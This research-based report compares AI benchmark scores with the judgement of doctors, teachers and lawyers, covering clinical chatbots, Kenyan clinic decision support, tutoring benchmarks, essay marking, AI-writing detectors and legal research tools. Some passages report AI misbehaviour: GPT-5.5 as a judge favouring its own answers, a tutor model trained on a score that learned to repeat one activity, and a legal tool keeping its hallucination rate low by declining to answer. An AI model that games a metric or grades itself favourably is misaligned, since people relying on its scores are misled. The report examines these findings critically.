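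The physicians in Real-POCQi often disagreed with each other. When two of them judged the same pair of answers, their verdicts were within one point on the five-point scale 74% to 77% of the time, compared with 52% if both had chosen points at random. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the criteria and only 0.09 on ease of checking. One physician's verdict on one answer is therefore weak evidence. But random disagreement tends to shrink the average gap between systems, so it can't explain a consistent lead for OpenEvidence or opposite leads in two studies.

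One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would pool questions from both platforms, collect every system's answers on the same day, and randomly assign the answers to specialists or other physicians, who would either score each answer alone or compare it with another. If the winning system depended on which platform the questions came from, the likely cause would be the doctors' choice of tool. If it depended on the scoring method or the judge's specialty, the likely cause would be the grading. Researchers could also trim some answers to equal length to test the effect of length. An independent organisation should recruit the judges.

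Feng and colleagues have published their questions, answers and ratings, so an easier first step would be for the NYU physicians to score those answers one at a time. The reverse test isn't possible yet, because the NYU team has released only its scoring guide and some sample questions. A hospital would learn more from a small blinded test on its own doctors' questions than from either ranking.

### Can language models stand in for the specialists?

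Feng and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the physicians' comparisons. They measured how closely each LLM judge's ranking of the four systems matched the specialists' ranking with **Kendall's tau**:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give a tau of 1, and reversed rankings give −1. Four systems make six pairs, so if a judge's ranking swaps only the bottom two, it agrees with the other ranking on five pairs and disagrees on one, for a tau of (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

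| Judge | Average tau | Approximate share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 63% |
| All three combined | −0.07 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 40% |

Two random rankings would agree on half the pairs on average, so the combined jury did no better than chance. Yet the judges usually agreed with the specialists about which system was best, with GPT-5.5 the main exception. Two rankings with the same winner must agree on at least three of the six pairs, so their tau cannot be negative. GPT-5.5's average tau was negative, so it must have ranked another system above OpenEvidence on at least one criterion. Feng and colleagues found that it strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and usefulness.

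Tau is a harsh measure here because it counts every swap equally. The specialists' win differences for Claude and Gemini on accuracy were less than one point apart, so a judge that reversed their order would hardly be wrong. The researchers also gave the judges a simple prompt and little time to reason. Still, these results are a reason not to use an LLM judge to choose between systems of similar quality, particularly when it is judging its own answers. They also cast some doubt on the NYU team's HealthBench scores, because a panel of three AI models assigned them.

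### An AI second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Neither study followed patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. The best evidence on outcomes comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to check their notes for mistakes.

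In the first version, introduced in 2024, clinicians had to ask for advice. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and found no harmful advice. But *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026), the Kenyan study that Kucharski describes, reports that reviewers found actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 records (7.8%), and that 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 cases, clinicians fully removed a risk that had been in their original notes. If 7.8% of cases contained harmful advice, the chance of finding none in an audit of 100 would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers were probably applying different standards.

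In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that checks every visit automatically. It shows a green, yellow or red signal at each stage, and clinicians have to acknowledge a red warning before they can continue. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had this version with 49 who did not. Penda had split the clinicians at random. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

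All 36 clinicians who answered a survey said that AI Consult improved the care they gave, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. Another 21 clinicians with the tool did not answer. Clinicians also gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the AI responses they rated, but they rated only 12.5% of all responses.

Clinicians were less enthusiastic in practice at first. In the opening weeks, those who could see the tool's red warnings left problems uncorrected in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues who couldn't see the warnings. Penda then coached its staff and showed them how they compared with their peers, and the figure fell to 20%. The measured reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. A benchmark score for the underlying model could not have predicted this change, because the model was the same in both periods.

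To count errors, 108 physicians reviewed notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappas of 0.22 to 0.29). When GPT-4.1 reviewed the notes, it found a larger reduction in treatment errors, 21.5%. That may be because AI Consult had already prompted clinicians to write notes that satisfy an OpenAI model.

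Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of other patients said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients, and patients' reports are an imperfect measure. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

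*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that tested the effect on patients. The trial followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

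The raw figures slightly favour the control group, but patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or none. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, but not a small improvement.

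In a review of 2,000 visits, expert reviewers again preferred the AI group's work. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and the treatment plan were about 70% higher with AI Consult. But specific decisions that the researchers checked, including correct antibiotic use and diagnosis of high blood pressure, did not improve. Some of the better ratings may therefore reflect fuller notes, because AI Consult prompts for missing details.

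In the trial, a panel of six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and clinicians' responses to them. The panel considered 92% of the warnings safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and rejected the other 232 warnings. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 716 cases, so clinicians had fully or partly followed the advice in at least 484 of these. The panel may well have been right about good practice, but the main result gives little sign that these responses did patients much harm within two weeks.

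A clinician can still be right that the tool helped a particular patient. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant with a suspicious heart sound whom she would normally have sent home. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch the problem, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Nobody can check what she would have done without the tool, but her account is plausible and the trial doesn't contradict it. Cases like this are too rare to noticeably change an average across thousands of patients, and the harm from missing one might not appear within 14 days.

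### AI drafts of replies to patients

Doctors' opinions and measured results also differ for a more routine task, answering patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most using simulated messages or stored ones with the patients' names removed. Raters often considered the drafts at least as good as clinicians' own replies. In live use, however, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used.

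*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-week pilot in 2023 in which 162 Stanford clinicians could start their replies to patients from a GPT-4 draft. The average clinician used 20% of the available drafts. Replies took no less time than before, as measured by computer logs, but clinicians agreed about as strongly after the pilot as before it that the drafts would save time. Their average score for the burden of the work fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their exhaustion scores also fell.

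A draft might make work feel easier without making it faster, since the clinician doesn't have to start with a blank page. But the improvement in burden is uncertain because only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and the pilot had no comparison group, so other changes over the summer could have contributed. Opinions also varied by job. Clinical pharmacists in primary care used 44% of their drafts and were keen to recommend the tool, while primary care nurses used 11% and mostly were not keen to, although only a handful of people in each group answered.

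*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reports a similar result for 122 physicians at the University of California, San Diego. They spent longer reading messages and no less time replying, and their replies became longer, but they still valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), a later Dutch study, analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a hospital in Groningen. Clinicians made real use of the AI draft in 227 replies, or 25%. They started from the draft 58% of the time, but in more than half of those cases hardly any of its wording survived. Replies that made real use of the draft took a median of 153 seconds, against 157 seconds for replies written from scratch.

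## Do teachers rate AI in education as its test scores do?

An AI tutor is easier to check than a chatbot that answers doctors' questions, because researchers can give the pupils an exam afterwards. They can then compare the tutor's benchmark score with teachers' opinion of its teaching and with how much the pupils learned. Pupils have to sit the exam without the AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues found that high-school pupils with unrestricted AI help did better on maths practice but worse once they lost it.

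Few studies collect teachers' ratings of an AI tool, its benchmark scores and students' later exam results. Schools also use AI to mark essays and detect AI-written work, and for those uses no later exam can show whether the ratings or the benchmark scores were right.

### What tutoring benchmarks score

*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,490 exchanges in six science, maths and computing subjects, mostly at high-school level. Each ends where the tutor has to explain something again, comment on a pupil's work or give a hint. Subject experts wrote between 3 and 39 pass-or-fail criteria for each exchange, and an LLM grades the AI's reply against them.

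An important criterion is worth 5 points and a minor one is worth 1. Responses lose 5 points for some faults, such as giving the answer instead of a hint. The score is the points earned divided by the points available. A hint that met one important criterion and three minor ones would earn 8 out of 8, but only 3 out of 8, or 37.5%, if it also revealed the answer.

The judge agreed with human experts slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (78% against 75%). This is good evidence that it applies the criteria correctly, but not that the criteria describe good teaching. The absolute scores, the best of which was 56%, also mean little by themselves, because the researchers kept only exchanges on which at least three of five leading models scored below 50%.

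TutorBench's criteria can penalise a style of teaching. OpenAI says it wrote the instructions for its study mode with teachers and other education experts, yet study mode scored 47%, against 55% for the ordinary GPT-5. Study mode often gives part of an explanation and then asks the pupil a question, whereas TutorBench grades a single reply. Srinivasa and colleagues accept that the test doesn't suit partial answers, though they found that study mode's complete answers also met fewer criteria.

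Another well-known exercise, the BEA 2025 shared task, tested automated graders rather than tutors. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition among more than 50 teams, most of which built software to grade tutors' replies to pupils' maths mistakes. The software had to judge whether each reply recognised the mistake, located it, gave useful guidance and made clear what the pupil should do next. The organisers had already labelled the replies "yes", "no" or "to some extent" on each quality.

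The best entries scored between 58 and 72 out of 100 on macro F1, which averages performance over the three labels so that the most common one doesn't dominate. These scores measure how well software reproduced the organisers' labels, not how well any AI teaches.

The labels do allow a comparison of tutors. According to a tally in *LexiLogic at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (Bhattacharyya, Roy and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 clearly recognised the pupil's mistake in 234 of 250 replies, compared with 188 of 250 for expert human tutors. But the human experts made the next step clear in 200 replies, and GPT-4 in only 116. Which tutor looks better depends on which quality matters more, and the labels don't measure that.

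### Putting teachers' judgement into the test

Most tutoring benchmarks treat a given type of reply as good in every context. A teacher would say that the same hint can help one pupil and deprive another of the chance to think. *TutorMoments* (2026), a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, tries to capture this distinction.

The institute recruited 27 experienced maths teachers to read transcripts of real one-to-one tutoring sessions with US pupils in grades 2 to 7. The teachers marked moments when the tutor should have either made the problem more accessible (scaffolding) or asked for harder thinking (pushing for rigour). An AI model then takes over as tutor from that moment for three turns, while another model plays the pupil. An LLM-based scorer checks whether the tutor model made the kind of move the teachers wanted, without giving more help than the pupil needed.

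When the prompt only asked for good tutoring, the models tended to help too much and rarely pushed pupils to think harder. All seven did better when the prompt explained the choice between helping and holding back. The human tutors in the transcripts pushed appropriately at only 18% of the moments that called for it, less often than any model with the fuller prompt. This doesn't show that the models are better tutors, because the teachers had looked for moments when the human tutor could have done better.

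The teachers' answer key is also less certain than one for a maths test. In the accompanying paper, *When Help is Unhelpful* (Zhang, Ross and colleagues), the teachers who commented were unanimous 68% of the time on whether a moment called for scaffolding and 63% of the time on rigour. The benchmark uses the majority view, so a model can lose points for a choice that some experienced teachers would have made.

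The scorer also makes errors. When Zhang and colleagues compared its results with teachers' notes on the human sessions, it had found 90% of the cases of scaffolding but only 55% of the pushes for rigour. Some of the low scores for rigour may therefore be due to these errors.

### Training a tutor to raise its score

Developers often use a score as a target as well as a measurement. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) tested whether aiming for a score improves teaching. They asked AI tutors to plan five activities for an imaginary learner, including how difficult the content would be and how much support to give. A table gave each choice a score from −1 to +1 for how well it suited the learner, and the plan's score was the average.

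The researchers took the cases on which a leading model had scored worst and trained an openly available model to do better on them. The average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But when 31 trained educators rated the plans without knowing which were which, their average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

The arithmetic of the score explains why. If an activity earns s points, a plan of five activities scores

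S = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5

The scoring table does not account for changes in the learner. If the best activity earns 0.6, five copies of it also earn 0.6, and replacing one copy with an activity worth 0.3 lowers the score to 0.54. The trained model had learned to repeat the best activity in every case. Educators noticed the repetition because a pupil who has finished the first activity usually needs something different next.

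This is the clearest case in education of test scores and practitioners' judgments moving in opposite directions, and here the educators were surely right. The score may still have been useful for comparing tutors that nobody had trained to raise it. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz draw the same distinction between using a score to measure teaching and using it to train a model.

### Educators' comparison of AI and human tutors

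In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 35 people who reported teaching experience compared 210 pairs of text chats about maths word problems. One chat in each pair came from a human tutor and the other from a GPT-4 tutor with extra rules to prevent incorrect feedback. The raters did not know that either tutor was an AI.

The raters scored the AI higher than the human on all four qualities in the study, which were empathy, conciseness, scaffolding and engagement. The lead on engagement could easily be due to chance, and the other three leads were small. Five people judged each pair, and on a scale from −5 (all preferred the human) to +5 (all preferred the AI), the averages were between 0.25 and 0.65. The raters also disagreed with each other a lot, with kappas of 0.11 to 0.25.

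Three LLM judges also rated the AI as better, but by a far larger margin than the educators did. A developer who relied on those judges would have greatly overestimated the AI's lead.

The human tutors were at a disadvantage because they knew that the pupil was a simulation, which gave them less reason to be kind or patient. Their typing errors may also have counted against them. The raters saw only the first five turns of each chat, and they usually considered the AI more concise, although its full conversation was longer in 135 of the 210 pairs. The study shows that an AI can make a good first impression on educators, but it included no real pupils, so it could not check that impression against their learning.

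### Ratings compared with learning

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) has both expert ratings and learning results for largely the same AI tutors. It covers the GRE, an entrance exam for US graduate schools. The 2,383 participants took a practice test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, then took a second test. Separately, 51 expert tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems from different AI models without knowing which model produced them.

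The experts saw clear differences between the AI tutors, but students' test results did not differ detectably between them (p = 0.755). Experts particularly liked Anthropic's Opus models. Students taught by three versions of Opus improved by 16.0, 13.6 and 12.6 percentage points, which covers most of the range for the 12 AI tutors compared (12.1 to 16.0). Students with human tutors improved by 14.9 points, and those who watched videos by 7.8.

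The experts may still be right, because the figure for each AI tutor is uncertain by at least two points in either direction and the study could have missed modest differences. The experts also judged written materials rather than the live sessions, and an hour may be too short for a better lesson plan to matter. Their ratings did match students' experience in one respect. In maths, students tended to dispute fewer answers from the AI tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred.

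*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) provides the best record of teachers' judgments of an AI tutor in schools. It reports a trial by Google and the maths platform Eedi with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When a pupil in the tutoring group answered a question wrongly, the platform randomly assigned them help from either a human tutor alone or LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, supervised by a human tutor. The supervisor had to approve, edit or replace each of LearnLM's messages before the pupil saw it.

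The 17 tutors had to judge all 3,617 of LearnLM's messages, and they approved 74.4% of them without any change. Including messages with edits of only one or two characters, usually to an emoji, raises the figure to 76.4%. A later review of the edited messages found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

| Pupils who answered correctly | Written hint only | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
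|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The second row is the better test of learning. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. The tutors' approval and the pupils' results are both encouraging, though LearnLM's developers ran the trial. A qualified teacher also corrected a quarter of LearnLM's messages, so the results don't show how pupils would do with LearnLM alone.

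Tutors' most common reason for an edit was pacing (44% of edits). LearnLM often kept asking questions after a pupil had run out of patience. This is nearly the opposite of the fault in TutorMoments, where models helped too readily. The two findings are compatible because LearnLM had training for teaching and instructions to guide pupils through questions. Teachers' complaints about one AI tutor may not apply to another, even when both are built on similar models.

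It is unclear whether the tutors were right to make these edits. Some edits probably kept a frustrated pupil working, while others may have removed work that would have helped a pupil learn. To find out, researchers would have to send a random selection of harmless messages unedited and compare what those pupils learned with what pupils who got edited messages learned.

An earlier system, Tutor CoPilot, gave suggestions to human tutors, who wrote the messages themselves. Wang and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils (*Tutor CoPilot*, 2024). Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of lower-rated tutors. Tutors found it helpful but complained that some suggestions didn't suit the pupil's grade. As with LearnLM, practitioners found real faults in a tool that still seems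 to have helped on average.

Teachers can also use their judgement to design a tool instead of rating a finished one. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors built AI tools for their own courses, and the tools improved results on supervised exams in a trial of 7,200 students. This suggests that instructors often know what would help their students, but it doesn't show whether their ratings of someone else's tool would predict learning.

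There is much less evidence on teachers' verdicts than on clinicians'. Johns Hopkins could compare clinicians' answers to more than 28,000 sepsis alerts with later records, whereas the LearnLM trial lasted seven weeks and had 165 pupils. Stanford SCALE's *Homework Helper or AI Tutor?* cites meta-analyses in which tutoring raised achievement by an average of 0.29 to 0.37 standard deviations, but notes that there is less evidence for tutoring with less human involvement. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) describes the evidence for LLM tutors in classrooms as thin.

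### Marking essays

Test companies judge automated marking by how closely it matches human markers. They commonly use **quadratic weighted kappa**, which treats a two-point gap as four times as bad as a one-point gap:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the two scores for each essay) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Suppose a teacher marks 100 essays from 0 to 3, giving 20 essays a 0, 30 a 1, 30 a 2 and 20 a 3. A machine matches the teacher's score on 80 essays but marks ten of the 3s as 2s and ten of the 2s as 1s. The average squared gap is 20/100, or 0.20. If the machine's scores were unrelated to the teacher's, the average would be 1.90, so kappa is 1 − 0.20/1.90, or 0.89.

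That is a high score for a machine whose only errors are marking some of the better essays too harshly. A teacher would be right to complain, and kappa alone would not show why. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), Williamson, Xi and Breyer recommend a kappa of at least 0.70 and a difference of no more than 0.15 standard deviations between the average human and machine scores. The machine in this example would fail the second check, with a difference of about 0.21.

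The best-known dispute over automated marking is in Texas. In 2024, the state began using software to mark most written answers in STAAR, its school tests. The Texas Tribune reported that humans would rescore about a quarter of the answers. Some school leaders blamed the software for a rise in zeros, but the state disputed this. The Dallas school district later had people rescore thousands of tests, and many received higher scores.

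The share of scores that change on appeal doesn't measure the software's error rate, because districts choose which essays to send and have good reason to pick those they think deserved more. Suppose a district has 20,000 essays and sends 1,000 for rescoring, and 400 scores rise. That is 40% of the appealed scores, but if every other essay had the right score, only 2% of all scores would be wrong. The error rate could also be much higher, since nobody has checked the other 19,000 essays. Appeals are especially unlikely to reveal scores that were too high, because no district would want to appeal those.

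A changed score also doesn't prove that the software was wrong, since two human markers often disagree about an essay. For a fair comparison, two teachers would mark a random selection of essays without seeing the software's scores. The district could then check whether the software disagrees with each teacher more than the teachers disagree with each other.

### Detecting AI-written work

Turnitin, whose software many schools and universities use, says its AI detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of documents written entirely by people. Some other detectors have done much worse in independent tests. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors, not including Turnitin's, on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays.

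Those detectors are now old. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector they tested wrongly flagged almost no medium-length or long passages as AI-written. A school therefore needs evidence of how well its own detector works on writing like its pupils'.

As with sepsis alerts, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false flags when true cases are rare. Consider a school where 1,000 pupils each submit ten essays a year, and a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays:

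| Share of essays written by AI | False-alarm rate | AI essays flagged | Pupils' own essays flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 10% | 5% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 2% | 1% | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| 2% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 25% |

The school doesn't know how many pupils cheat, so it can't tell which row applies. Over a year of ten essays, an honest pupil would also have a 9.6% chance of at least one false flag, assuming a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors. But the errors probably fall repeatedly on pupils whose style resembles an AI's.

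Vanderbilt University made a similar calculation when it switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the previous year, so a 1% false-alarm rate would have meant about 750 false flags. The university also objected that Turnitin gave little explanation of how the detector worked, which would make it hard for teachers to check a flag or students to contest one.

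Teachers' unaided judgement is not a safe alternative. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence "infiltration" of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe and colleagues secretly submitted AI-written answers to exams at the University of Reading, and markers failed to flag 94% of them. The study did not measure how often markers falsely accuse students of using AI.

A school can't learn that rate, for teachers or for detectors, from ordinary disciplinary cases, because it seldom knows for certain who wrote a disputed essay. It could test both on a mix of essays that pupils wrote under supervision and AI-written essays on the same topics. The supervised essays should include plenty by pupils who are still learning English.

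## Do lawyers and judges rate legal AI as its test scores do?

A lawyer can check an AI tool's citation by reading the case, so it is easier to prove an error in legal research than to prove who wrote a pupil's essay. But checking takes time, and lawyers answer to the court for anything they miss. Many now use AI every week and still worry about its errors, even though AI tools have outscored lawyers on some tests. Judges who set bail use simpler software that gives a statistical risk score. When judges override the score, what defendants do after release can help show whether overriding it was the right decision.

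### Stanford's test of legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the US. Both sell AI tools that use **retrieval-augmented generation** (RAG), in which software searches a legal database and passes the results to a language model along with the user's question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

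In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not pick out ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice, and 70 depended on place or date, such as those about overturned precedents. Another 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. One of the 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels.

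The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its main points. Only correct answers with valid sources counted as accurate.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
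| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database. But Ask Practical Law AI kept its rate low mostly by not answering, as the last column shows.

A quick check would miss many of the errors. Lexis+ AI, for example, described a rule from *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is a real case, and the link to it worked, but it overturned *Arturo D.* LexisNexis could call this citation hallucination-free because the case exists, even though a lawyer who relied on it in court would be badly wrong about the law.

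The grading was fairly consistent. Another grader, using only the written rules, gave the same verdict on 85% of a sample of 48 answers (kappa 0.77). Physicians agreed far less when they compared chatbots' answers or looked for errors in Kenyan clinic notes, perhaps because judging whether a case supports a statement is a narrower task than judging whether a patient received good care.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, so the hallucination rates of 17% and 33% are not estimates of how often the tools fail in everyday use. But the rates were also high on general research questions, which the tools are mainly meant to answer.

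### The companies' replies

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's research tool. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product, since Practical Law is a library of how-to guides. The complaint was reasonable, but the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). It then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated almost twice as often as either of the other two tools.

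Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed an accuracy of about 90%. Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements, according to the company's account quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Incomplete answers explain only part of the gap between 90% and Stanford's 42%. Without them, Westlaw's accuracy in the Stanford test would be 42 out of 75, or 56%. The rest of the gap must come from easier questions, more lenient grading or both in the company's tests, but outsiders can't tell which without seeing its questions and grades.

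The company also said that customers who tried the tool before its release were "extraordinarily positive even when they found inaccuracies themselves". This is a vendor's account of its own customers, but it is plausible, because a lawyer who expects to check everything may be happy with a tool that finds useful cases quickly, even if it sometimes misdescribes them.

LexisNexis said its own analysis had found far fewer hallucinations and that the researchers had used a broader definition. The definition can change the result considerably. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that combined standard search methods with language models. When one system using GPT-5 answered questions about EU data protection law, 36% of its answers contained at least one claim the reference material did not support, but only 5% contained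 a claim the material contradicted.

Longer answers also raise the rate. If each claim in an answer has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among *n* claims is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The best system on the same questions made about 18 claims per answer, and on average 1.5% of the claims in each answer were unsupported. The formula gives a 24% chance of at least one such claim, close to the 20% that Das and colleagues found. A vendor could truthfully describe such a system as 98.5% accurate even though a lawyer using it would get an unsupported claim in one answer in five. Westlaw's answers in the Stanford test averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, which may explain some of the difference between their scores.

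### Newer products

The tools in the Stanford test date from early 2024, and both companies have replaced or updated them. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested newer tools that compare laws across all 50 US states. They asked the tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. The answer key came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor take more than six months to compile.

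| Tool | Accuracy | Share of relevant laws found | Share of "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA (Stanford) | 83% | 87% | 76% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% | 89% | 94% |

The two commercial tools have similar accuracy but would frustrate a lawyer for different reasons. Westlaw's reported many laws that don't exist, which a lawyer could discover by reading the statutes it cited. The Lexis tool missed most of the laws, which checking its citations wouldn't reveal. It also changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50, and its accuracy on them rose from 66% to 83%.

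The last row of the table shows that the government lawyers who wrote the answer key also made mistakes. STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped develop, gave 181 "yes" answers that were wrong according to the key. When the researchers read the statutes, they found that STARA was right in 135 of these cases and the lawyers had missed the law. STARA's benchmark score was therefore too low.

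Afane and colleagues fully corrected the answer key only when scoring STARA, which makes the comparison with the other tools somewhat unfair. But in a sample of 47 of Westlaw's apparent false alarms, only five turned out to be real laws. If the same proportion held for all 596, Westlaw's accuracy would rise by about four percentage points and remain far below STARA's. Westlaw's tool also limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut background that the other tools received. Westlaw's customers face the same limit, so it does little to excuse the tool's results.

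These results cover one area of law and one demanding task, so they don't give an error rate for ordinary research with current products. Court records do show that errors persist. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' newer assistant. Newer general-purpose models are not reliably better. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

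### Tests that AI tools win

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, has published two comparisons of legal AI with lawyers. The first, in February 2025, covered seven tasks, including summarising documents and editing contracts. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), software graded the answers against reference answers. AI tools beat the lawyers on four tasks and tied on one. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the lawyers did better at editing contracts and searching company filings.

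The second comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR* report of October 2025, covered legal research. Large US law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. Lawyers from another firm answered the questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The four AI tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

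Practitioners wrote the questions, set the reference answers and did the grading, so this was both a benchmark and a blinded practitioner assessment. Lawyers preferred the AI's work when they did not know whose it was, perhaps partly because it was longer. The human answers were usually shorter and received fewer zeros, but they lost marks for omitting points in the reference answer. On a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over non-profit organisations, the lawyers scored 18% because they omitted most of the exceptions, while the AI tools scored 80% to 100%. The short answer might still suit a colleague with a narrow question, though a client might want the exceptions.

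The lawyers did better when a question depended on professional context. One question used the words "sponsor" and "broker" without saying that they referred to sales of securities. The lawyers understood this and scored 100%, while several AI tools took it for a question about property and scored between 3% and 80%.

Vals AI also reports that the AI tools beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they did better. These figures imply an overall AI lead of about 21 points, roughly three times the lead in the main scores. The main scores are probably more reliable, because Vals AI explains how it calculated them.

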